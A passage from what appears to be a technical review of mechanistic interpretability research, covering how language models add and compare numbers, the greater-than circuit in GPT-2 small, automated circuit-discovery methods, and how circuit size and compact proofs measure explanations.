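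The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons with one label reduced accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the label, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons chosen for each prompt, using only the labels that fit its numbers and its answer, reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers at any training stage examined. So the labels predict which neurons a particular sum needs.

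They also asked why the model makes mistakes. When it got a sum wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support than when it got a sum right, even though there were slightly more of them.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues say that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark present their helix as an algorithm. At least for addition, much of the disagreement between the two accounts seems to be about terminology.

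A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is a heuristic neuron in one vocabulary and a Fourier neuron with period 5 in the other. Naganna and colleagues provide a useful count. They found the neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for addition whether the problem is an equation, a line of Python or a word problem, and labelled them by Nikankin and colleagues' method. For equations, the most common labels were:

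| What the neuron responds to | Labels | Nearest equivalent in the Fourier account |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of the result | 808 | period 10 for the last digit, 100 for the last two |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | the matching short period |
| Size range of the result | 387 | the rough size signal |
| Digits of an input | 222 | periodic code for an input |
| Size range of an input | 167 | rough size of an input |

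A neuron can have several labels, and Naganna and colleagues don't make the comparison in the right column. About 79% of the labels concern the result, and most of those are for digits or remainders. This is roughly what one would expect if neurons read from or wrote to a periodic code for the sum, together with a signal for its size.

The Fourier description doesn't fit perfectly. For example, a neuron that fires only for results between 150 and 180 has a single bump in its activation instead of a repeating wave. Any pattern can be built from enough waves, so a Fourier description is informative only if a few are enough. In GPT-J, fitted waves recovered only three quarters of the performance, and the top neurons look different from some that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

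The findings may differ partly because the papers study different stages of the computation. Feucht and colleagues describe the layer that computes the sum, where neurons fall neatly into groups by period. Nikankin and colleagues cover all the layers from there to the output, where the model converts the sum into a preference for one token out of many thousands. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that this later stage is less regular in GPT-J too. Its neurons promote numbers periodically, but simple waves describe the pattern poorly.

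Yan adds some evidence that the later code is still circular. Yan changed single digits in Llama-3-8B's answers by subtracting the direction for the old digit from the residual stream and adding the one for the new digit, which could turn 423 into 453. A direction for the last digit usually stopped working when the tens digits were different, but worked again after a suitable rotation. Circular features are a natural explanation, because on a circle with period 100 the step from 3 to 6 points in the opposite direction to the step from 53 to 56. A fixed direction for "ends in 6" should need no rotation, though other codes could also rotate with context.

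Describing the neurons as a bag of separate rules also suggests that they work independently, but the 28 neurons in layer 18 seem to cooperate. Each writes in its own direction, and only the sum of their outputs gives the right remainder. The model also uses the same neurons for numbers, months, days and hours. This is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests, so the Fourier description seems better to me in this respect.

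The form of the question also matters little. Naganna and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both formats and that the failures come from the circuit's state. The experiment clearly shows that these neurons carry the answer. But copying their activations from a successful run supplies the right answer whatever caused the failure, so the cause could equally be that earlier layers processed the question incorrectly.

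The heuristic account has more support outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on multiplication by 1.5. It raised the logit of the right answer by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation, so the number vectors must contain useful information that the helix omits. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to it. Circular codes suit addition, but multiplication and division have no equally simple rule on the same circles.

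## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to the 67 acceptable continuations, the numbers from 33 to 99. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to four MLPs and the attention heads that bring them the start year. They could not fully establish how the MLPs compare years, so their explanation is less detailed than the one for modular addition. However, their circuit comes from a language model trained on ordinary text, while the modular addition network was trained only on that task.

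### The year-span task

The task depends on how GPT-2 splits years into tokens. Very common years, such as 1700, are single tokens, while 1732 becomes "17" and "32". Hanna and colleagues used only start years that split into two tokens, because 1700 is always one token in training, so GPT-2 doesn't learn from it to predict "00" after "17". They combined start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and tested the model on 10,000 sentences.

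They used two scores. For a start year ending in 32, these are

probability difference = P(33 to 99) − P(00 to 32)

cutoff sharpness = P(33) − P(31)

GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure without using the start year. It would score low on cutoff sharpness, which is high only if the probability jumps just after the start year. GPT-2 small's average cutoff sharpness was 6.0%, which is low mainly because the model spreads its probability over many years.

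The most likely answer was always a valid year. Probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, presumably because events in the training text rarely last longer.

### Tracing the route back from the logits

For the comparison input, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. After "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", every number from 02 upwards is valid. If part of the network normally raises the probability of years after the start year, its output from this run will also raise the probability of 02 to 32. Inserting that output into the run on 1732 should therefore make the model give more probability to these wrong answers.

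They then used path patching to work backwards from the logits, replacing the signal from one part at a time. GPT-2 small's layers and heads are numbered from 0 to 11, so head 9.1 below is head 1 in layer 9, and MLP 11 is the last MLP.

1. Of all 144 heads and 12 MLPs, MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits.
2. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
3. MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, so they patched both routes at once. It depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
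4. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. MLP 8 depended on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

An MLP at the last position has no access to the vector at "32", so the search eventually had to lead to attention heads. Many of these heads also had a weaker direct effect on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues included those connections.

This gives seven heads. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list eight in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, where they use the circuit as a reference. The eighth is head 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues' text mentions only for a different prompt. (Two of their captions also name heads 7.11 and 8.10 where the text has 7.10 and 8.11, probably because someone swapped the numbers.) One head makes little difference to the explanation, but it matters for later studies that grade a search method by how many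 heads of the manual circuit it finds.

Hanna and colleagues next tested the circuit as a whole. When only the circuit received the real start year and everything else received 01, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. The cutoff became slightly sharper, at 8%. In the opposite test, with 01 in the circuit and the real year everywhere else, the probability difference was −36.6%, so the model mostly gave invalid years.

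A negative score is easier to interpret next to the score for a fully corrupted model. Michael Hanna later returned to this task with Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, where they measured that score as −46% on a similar set of 1,000 sentences. On their scale, where the corrupted model is 0% and the full model is 100%, the circuit recovers about 93% of the behaviour and the rest of the network recovers about 7% without it. These percentages are approximate because the two sets of sentences differ.

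Other circuits of similar size and location performed badly if they shared no heads or no MLPs with the original circuit. If they kept at least one complete route from the start year to the logits, each additional part they shared with the original improved performance.

The comparison input is imperfect because it changes where the heads attend as well as what they copy. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads attend less to the start year when it ends in 01. This change in attention seems to have a modest effect, since corrupting only the queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while corrupting the values disrupted it completely.

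They also traced the values back to the input. At the position of "32", the heads read mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and from three heads in layer 0. A circuit that includes these parts and runs from the tokens to the logits still had a probability difference of 71.5%.

### What each part does

At the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix to see how it would affect each logit. In every case, the output raised the logit for those two digits more than for any other token. The heads alone therefore favour a wrong answer, because the end year must be later than the start year. The later MLPs use the heads' output to determine which year to compare with.

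The same calculation for the MLPs gave three patterns. The table also shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues corrupted only an MLP's direct route to the logits, or only its routes through later MLPs.

| Part | Years it favours | Drop from corrupting the direct route | Drop from corrupting the indirect routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | no cutoff, but the start year stands out | 14% | 39% |
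| MLP 9 | all years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | all years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not reported | none possible |

MLPs 9, 10 and 11 make the comparison together, and MLP 8 mostly supplies them with information. MLP 11 also seems to limit how long the event can last, so the circuit includes some of what the model has learned about wars and dynasties as well as the arithmetic.

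Multiplying by the output matrix ignores the rescaling that GPT-2 applies just before the logits. Hanna and colleagues checked whether this distorts the results by corrupting each part's direct route to the logits and recording how the logits changed. The patterns differed only in size.

### How neurons compare numbers together

Hanna and colleagues looked most closely at MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Corrupting most of them one at a time had almost no effect. None of the important ones could compare two numbers alone, for a reason that follows from how an MLP works. If neuron *i* has activation *aᵢ*(*s*) when the start year is *s*, and its output weights change the logit of year *y* by *wᵢ*(*y*) for each unit of activation, then the whole layer contributes

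*a₁*(*s*) *w₁*(*y*) + *a₂*(*s*) *w₂*(*y*) + … + *a₃₀₇₂*(*s*) *w₃₀₇₂*(*y*)

The start year can strengthen or weaken a single neuron's pattern but can't change its shape. Greater-than needs a cutoff that moves with the start year, which a sum of several neurons can provide.

Suppose there are nine neurons, one for each of the numbers 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each fires with strength 1 if the start year is at least its number, and lowers the logit of every year up to that number by 1. These neurons are invented, but they show how the sum works:

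| Start year | Logit of 05 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For a start year of 47, the neurons for 10, 20, 30 and 40 fire and together make the early years less likely. The cutoff is only roughly right, because 45 should be less likely too. Adding a neuron for 47 would correct this.

The real neurons are messier. The fourth most important one favours later years whatever the start year is, while the third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50. But the contributions of the top ten add up to a rough version of greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 add up to a consistent step just after the start year. Hanna and colleagues report that other MLPs in the circuit work the same way.

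This shows that the neurons' outputs add up to the comparison. It does not explain how each neuron comes to fire for particular start years.

### Years in order

A possible answer is that the model's number vectors are arranged in order. Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors that enter the MLPs along the two directions in which they vary most, and the points ran clockwise by start year. The outputs of a head in the circuit had the same order, but those of a head outside it did not. Most of the order is already present in the model's embeddings of two-digit numbers, although 02 to 09 form a separate group.

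A neuron could easily use this arrangement to fire for all years above some value. However, removing the plotted directions hardly changed the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues also removed the start year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, a method that erases all the information about a property that a linear classifier could use. This lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

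A loss of 17 points is small compared with the drop to −36.6% when the circuit receives the wrong year. The MLPs must therefore be able to get most of the information they use in some other form. The first of the two experiments is weaker because two directions may be too few. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers in GPT-J used nine values, and removing any two would leave much of the information in place.

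### Prompts that use the circuit, rightly or wrongly

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit works beyond sentences about wars, using three other prompts in which a larger number should come next. They kept only the original circuit's connections and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
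| The price of a luxury good, ranging from 1732 to "17" dollars | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

An appendix gives recovery of more than 90% for both of the first two prompts, which doesn't match the 88.9%. On the list of years, the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads, 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three parts raised recovery to 90.3%. The circuit isn't specific to one sentence, but the model can use additional parts when the format changes.

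The circuit also produces wrong answers. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the next number should be smaller than 32, and the same is true for an event that lasted from 732 BC to a later year BC, but GPT-2 small predicts larger numbers in both cases. The original circuit again recovers more than 90% of this behaviour, and corrupting parts of it improves the model's answers. This improvement is the most convincing sign that GPT-2 small uses the same mechanism here, because an unrelated mechanism would be unlikely to improve when parts of the greater-than circuit are corrupted.

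Hanna and colleagues also gave the model lists of random years from a single century, where no order is correct. After short lists, it mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. This tendency weakened as the lists grew, and once a list contained 20 years, larger and smaller numbers were equally likely. The greater-than circuit was responsible here too. GPT-2 small therefore seems to predict that dates will increase unless the list contains a fair amount of evidence that they don't.

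On some other prompts, the task called for the greater-than circuit, but the model used a different set of heads and MLPs. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it always repeated 32. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicted the next whole number instead of continuing in steps of two. On a list of decreasing years, it gave similar probability to numbers above and below the last one.

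### Memorised facts or arithmetic

The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver the start year and the MLPs make the years they have memorised as later more likely. It could also use a general representation of how large numbers are. Hanna and colleagues think it is something in between. The lack of causal evidence for the ordered vectors, and the failures on "smaller than" and on equal steps, count against a general ability to do arithmetic. But the model detects many situations that call for a larger number, finds the right number to compare with, and applies the same mechanism to prices and lists, so it has done more than memorise particular sentences.

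The small number of neurons involved also suggests something more compact than a list of separate facts. A complete table for 97 start years and 100 end years would have 9,700 entries, but ten neurons reproduce its rough shape. However, it is hard to test the model on comparisons that were not in its training data. Nanda and colleagues could withhold 70% of the pairs when training a modular-addition network, whereas GPT-2 small's training data probably included periods starting in almost every two-digit year. Correct answers on such years are compatible with either explanation.

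### Automated searches

Searching by hand took many rounds of path patching, with researchers deciding after each round what to patch next. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC, which uses patching to find unimportant edges and removes them. Hsu and colleagues report that ACDC often takes hours and misses some groups of heads. Greater-than has since become a standard task for comparing faster methods, with Hanna and colleagues' circuit as the reference.

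Edge attribution patching saves time by estimating the effect of each edge instead of measuring it. If *z* is the signal on an edge in the clean run and *z′* the signal in the corrupted run, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ (*z′* − *z*) · (gradient of the loss in the clean run)

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of corrupting each edge in the model, using only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. The estimate fails when the loss is flat around the clean signal but rises further away, because the gradient is then zero and the edge appears useless even though corrupting it would raise the loss. To address this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov average the gradient over five inputs, most of them blends of the clean and corrupted sentences. They call this method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG.

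On the greater-than task, EAP-IG found small circuits that were about 10 points more faithful than those from the simpler method. It also recovered the manual circuit's heads, MLPs and edges more accurately. Finding the right heads and MLPs doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because a search can still leave out connections that they need. The simpler method's smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's heads and MLPs was only 51% faithful.

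Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also repeated the test on prices and lists of years, but searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Each of the three greater-than circuits had at least 60% of heads and MLPs in common with another, counting all those in either circuit, and about 40% of edges. Circuits for unrelated tasks often shared only 5 to 15% of their edges. Each greater-than circuit also performed well on the other two prompts. These results, from a different method, support the conclusion that the model reuses its mechanism.

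Hsu and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition, splits the output of a head into its average and its deviation from that average. It then calculates how the deviation passes through each later layer, without ablating anything. The search covers only attention heads and keeps every MLP, so for a fair comparison they also ran the manual circuit's heads with every MLP intact:

| What the model keeps | Probability difference | Correct guesses |
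|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.7% | 99.2% |
| The eight listed heads and all MLPs | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Heads found by contextual decomposition and all MLPs | 76.1% | 98.1% |
| The manual circuit, without most MLPs | 72.7% | not reported |

(The same table gives a score of −2.095 with all heads ablated. A probability difference can't be lower than −1, and the number also appears in the results for another task, so it is probably a copying error.)

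Hsu and colleagues' best circuit for greater-than contained 5.5% of the heads, or 8 of 144. It was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the heads. They don't list the heads, so the table shows that their circuit works about as well as the manual one, but not that the two contain the same heads. More generally, they found that manual circuits did better than automatically found ones of the same size.

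O'Neill and Bui (2024) avoid ablation in a different way in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. They train one on head outputs from only ten sentences. Half have a valid answer, like "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", and half don't, like "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19". For each head and sentence, they record which feature is most active. They count a head as part of the circuit if many of its features appear only in the sentences with a valid answer. On GPT-2 small, this usually takes less than 15 seconds, and the resulting greater-than circuit matched the manually identified one better than ACDC's did.

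In this contrast, unlike the one in the original search, both sentences contain the same start year and only the final century changes. A head that copied the start year would produce much the same output in both cases, so it isn't obvious why this contrast should reveal the right heads. The heads may attend less to the start year when no valid answer exists, since the last token affects their attention.

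All of these methods find that a few heads are enough to deliver the start year, and they rank roughly the same heads highly, which is evidence that the original list wasn't just the result of using one particular procedure. But scoring a method by how well it matches the manual circuit can't reveal what the manual circuit lacks. The methods also differ in which edges they include and how much of the MLPs they keep, so "the greater-than circuit" refers to slightly different objects in different studies.

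### Features instead of neurons

The searches show which parts matter but reveal little about how MLP 10 makes the comparison. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) returned to that question in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP, trained to give the same output as the original from the same input, but with only a few of its features active at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each transcoder feature responds to only one.

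Transcoders also make connections between layers easier to read. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same position is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A similar formula applies to connections through an attention head.

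Dunefsky and colleagues started from a single prompt and found that the most important routes led through head 9.1 to features in MLP 10, as in the original circuit. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", with YY ranging from 00 to 99. The features that varied most across these prompts received their strongest input, through head 9.1, from first-layer features that respond to two-digit numbers. They found the same connections from the weights alone. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

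Each of the three features that varied most fires for a range of start years, raising the logits of years after that range and lowering those of years before it. These features resemble the invented neurons above and the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. This suggests that MLP 10 compares years by adding up several rough rules, each for a different part of the century.

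To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable of each and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 of each, the features performed better. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raises all years equally. They also report results without that feature, but removing it after seeing that it does harm makes the features look somewhat better than they should. Still, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons.

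The transcoder only approximates MLP 10, so it never fully reproduced MLP 10's behavior. The description in terms of ranges therefore applies to a simplified copy that behaves much like the original. It also covers only one of the three MLPs that make the comparison, and nobody has shown that MLPs 9 and 11 use the same kind of rules.

### Evidence from larger models

There is much less evidence about greater-than in larger models. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov repeated their circuit searches in GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-2.8B to test the search method on larger graphs. Where the methods differed, EAP-IG again found the more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues discuss how hard it was to find circuits for some other tasks, but they don't comment on greater-than or check whether the circuit's parts have the same roles as in GPT-2 small. Even a highly faithful greater-than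 circuit in these models would show only that a small part of the network is enough to reproduce the model's behavior on the task.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across model sizes and stages of training. They found that similar algorithms recur even though the particular heads and MLPs vary, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Shao and colleagues cite this as a general result and do not connect it to greater-than. If it does apply to greater-than, a larger model should also have heads that copy the start year and MLPs that favour later years, but in different layers.

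Shao and colleagues ask whether a small model's circuit can predict a larger model's circuit. They give every head and MLP in the small model an importance score, then train a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the larger model. The training adjusts the matrix so that the highest-scoring parts preserve the larger model's output. In the hardest test, they train the matrix on five tasks and apply it to a sixth.

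The main experiment uses a matrix to predict circuits in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from one with 1 billion. The score is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a random matrix scores 0.25. On tasks not used to fit the matrix, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits calculated directly in the larger model. Prediction worked less well when the models differed more in size, and much less well in the Qwen-2.5 family.

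Shao and colleagues treat the direct calculation as an upper bound, so it is odd that a prediction beat it. But the direct scores were weak, and for subtraction they were no better than random, at 0.25. The matrix also learns from the larger model's own outputs, so some of its success may reflect which parts of that model are generally important. However, scrambling the small model's scores removed most of the advantage on most tasks, so the small model does contribute information.

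Greater-than is not among the six tasks, which cover names, multiple-choice questions, addition and subtraction. It would also be hard to transfer to Llama 3 unchanged. The year-span prompt works because GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32". Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to at least 999 and may split years elsewhere.

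## How small the three circuits are and why they could be found

The networks in which researchers found the three circuits differ in almost everything that affects how easy a network is to study.

| | Induction heads | Modular addition | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two attention layers, no MLPs | one layer | GPT-2 small, 12 layers |
| Training | ordinary text | 30% of the pairs of numbers, nothing else | ordinary text |
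| Possible inputs | no practical limit | 12,769 | about 92,000 sentences of one form, no practical limit beyond them |
| Can researchers work out the right answer in advance? | yes for repeated random tokens, rarely for ordinary text | yes, one answer for each pair | yes, but as a set of valid years |
| Contrasting input | the first copy of a random sequence, before anything repeats | none, because researchers ran every pair | the same sentence with a start year ending in 01 |
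| Parts involved | a previous-token head and several induction heads | all four heads and most of 512 neurons | seven heads and four whole MLPs |
| Finest level explained | the weight matrices of single heads | single neurons, as waves | sums over groups of neurons in one MLP |

The figure of 92,000 comes from combining the 120 nouns and 768 start years that Hanna and colleagues drew from. Their paper gives a narrower range of centuries elsewhere, so the real number may be smaller. The comparison depends only on the last two digits of the start year, which take 97 values, so the team could plot the model's average answer for each one.

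### Few parts, few dimensions or a short description

A circuit can be small because it has few parts, because its signals take up few dimensions of the network's activations, or because a person can describe its method briefly. None of the three circuits is clearly small in all three senses.

The induction circuit needs only two kinds of head, and its method can be described in one sentence. In the simplified task that Muşat and colleagues studied, three adjustable numbers accounted for nearly all of what 114,688 weights did. But the circuit needs more than a handful of dimensions, because it has to tell tens of thousands of tokens apart to match and copy them.

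The modular-addition circuit takes up almost the whole network. All four heads contribute, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow the predicted waves. But its method is short, and the output depends on only ten directions in the neuron activations.

The greater-than circuit has few parts if each MLP counts as one. It uses seven attention heads and four MLPs, or 11 of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. But each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so the four together have 12,288, a third of the model's total. Most of these neurons probably matter little, since ten neurons in MLP 10 were enough for a rough version of the comparison. It is unclear how many dimensions carry the start year. Erasing everything about the start year that a linear classifier could read from the heads' outputs left most of the behaviour intact, so the signal can't lie only in a few simple directions. The behaviour is easy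 to describe, but researchers can only partly describe how the neurons produce it.

### A simple algorithm spread over many neurons

Modular addition shows most clearly that a short algorithm can be spread across many neurons. In the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues analysed, each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. For one of the network's four key frequencies, the gaps between neighbouring neurons' phases average 0.054 radians. A full circle is 6.28 radians, so roughly 116 neurons contribute at that frequency.

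No single neuron in this group adds two numbers, and none has a special role in the calculation. The gaps between their phases have a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as the average gap, which is about what one would expect if the phases fell at random around the circle. The sum comes out right because there are enough neurons to cover the whole circle. In the other networks that Yip and colleagues trained, about 84% of the neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency.

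No small group of neurons does the addition in such a network. Ablating neurons one at a time would be misleading, because each ablation removes only one of 116 rectangles and barely changes the area. Similarly, no single neuron in MLP 10 of the greater-than circuit can compare two years.

The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how complicated an algorithm is. A search for the smallest set of parts could also miss a simple explanation, because the simplicity may appear only after someone adds the neurons up in the right way.

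### More faithfulness, many more edges

The number of parts in a circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both started from the published model and trained on the same additional billion tokens of web text. The standard version trained as usual, while half the loss for the adversarially trained version came from text whose token vectors an automated attack had shifted slightly to make the next token harder to predict.

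Elimadi used the gradient-based search EAP-IG to rank all 32,491 edges on 200 greater-than prompts, then measured how faithful the highest-ranked edges were on their own. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Edges kept | Standard version | Adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38 | 31 |
| 64 | 66 | 65 |
| 128 | 88 | 88 |
| 256 | 92 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 89 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 99 |
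| 4,000 | 87 | 99 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 96 |

Both versions recover 88% of the behaviour with 128 edges, or 0.4% of the total. To reach 95%, the standard version needs 8,000 edges, a quarter of the network, and the adversarially trained version needs 2,000. So the standard version's greater-than circuit is tiny if the target is 85% and rather large if it is 95%.

These sizes are approximate. Elimadi tested only certain numbers of edges, and adding edges sometimes made the circuit worse, as it did for the standard version at 4,000 edges. The search also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, since a better ranking might reach 95% with fewer edges.

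The difference between the two versions is harder to interpret because adversarial training also weakened the behaviour. The probability difference was 0.67 in the standard version and 0.44 in the adversarially trained one, so Elimadi doesn't treat greater-than as a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues' task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, allows a fairer comparison because both versions were over 99% accurate on it. Both needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness. To reach 95%, the standard version needed 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained version needed 2,000.

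Simpler representations don't always come with smaller circuits. On the name task, the adversarially trained model used 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features than the standard model, but it needed as many edges to reach 85% faithfulness and about twice as many to reach 70%.

### How long a proof the explanation allows

A short description of a network can easily leave out much of what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest a stricter way to measure an explanation, which is to use it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, then look at both that figure and the length of the proof. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but this proof is extremely long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees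 high accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 transformers that were simpler than the networks in any of the three cases. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and was trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

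| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| What each path does as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that a network of this kind must get an input right if it gets right all of these sequences that have the same largest and last numbers as the input and contain only numbers from it. The third proof also uses the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. This removes many more cases but makes the guarantee much weaker.

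The guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets everything the explanation leaves out to the most harmful values, instead of to an average. Small errors in several matrices can then multiply. When they simplified each matrix separately, the worst case became so bad that the proof guaranteed nothing, although the real error was small. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

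Still, the results suggest that the method does measure understanding. In some of the shortest proofs, the researchers replaced the table of attention scores with a single direction. The better that direction described a network, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee with a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to jointly assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it.

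Of the three circuits, researchers have applied this approach only to modular addition. For the MLP in Yip and colleagues' network, checking all 3,481 inputs takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. Treating the MLP as an integral reduces this to about 512 × 128 + 3,481, or 69,000. They repeated the calculation for 100 more networks that fitted their description well. In most cases the actual error was below 10%, but the median upper bound they could prove on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

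So the integral is a real explanation by this standard, but an incomplete one, because the proof can't fully account for how the rectangles' errors cancel. A similar proof for greater-than would be harder still. Without an explanation of why each neuron fires for particular start years, it would probably require running the model for every start year.

### Conditions that all three cases share

In all three cases the answer is a single token, so one set of logits contains the whole answer. A researcher can calculate how much each part of the model adds directly to those logits. If the answer took several tokens, the model would have to run several times, each run depending on the last.

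Researchers could also work out the right answer by a simple rule and change the input in one respect at a time. They could choose whether to repeat a random sequence, change the last two digits of a start year, or change one of the two numbers in a sum. Nanda and colleagues didn't need to choose such contrasts, because they could compare all the inputs at once.

These conditions make a search possible, but they don't ensure that the circuit is small. The name task has a one-token answer, a clear rule and inputs that differ in one respect, and it runs in the same model as greater-than. Yet in Elimadi's standard version, the best 128 edges recovered only 13% of the behaviour on the name task, compared with 88% on greater-than. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 heads, while the greater-than circuit has seven. Greater-than seems unusually compact even among behaviours that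 researchers can study this way.

### What only modular addition has

Modular addition had several other advantages, so three cases aren't enough to tell which mattered most. Greater-than had the fewest and is also the least well explained of the three.

Researchers can run every possible input, which helped them check the explanation more than it helped them find it. Nanda and colleagues had every activation but still couldn't explain how the MLP multiplies.

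Existing mathematics probably helped more. Trigonometry provides a complete method for modular addition, so once Nanda and colleagues had seen waves in the activations, they could use trigonometric identities to predict which patterns the output weights should contain and the relative sizes of the terms. Researchers studying greater-than knew the right answers but had no standard theory of how a layer of neurons should compare two years. Induction heads required no such theory, because matching and copying are simple enough to recognise directly in the weights.

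Familiar mathematics can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. An explanation based on group theory fitted the logits of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, but Stander and colleagues later found that the neurons worked differently.

Weight decay is a weaker candidate. Nanda and colleagues set it to 1, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01 and still found neurons with regular waves and phases. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer MLP on 80% of the pairs without weight decay, and it reached perfect accuracy on the rest. But a network that generalises isn't necessarily easy to understand. According to Hwang and Park, weight decay acts mainly after the network has learned to generalise, when it compresses the number vectors into a few dimensions. If so, weight decay could help explain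 why the circuit was easy to recognise.

### Symmetry in the task

Hwang and Park argue that networks generalise because they learn a task's symmetries, which are changes to the input that leave the answer the same or change it predictably. For instance, swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, and three numbers have the same sum whichever two are added first. Hwang and Park think these symmetries, together with a tendency towards few dimensions, explain why the number vectors form circles.

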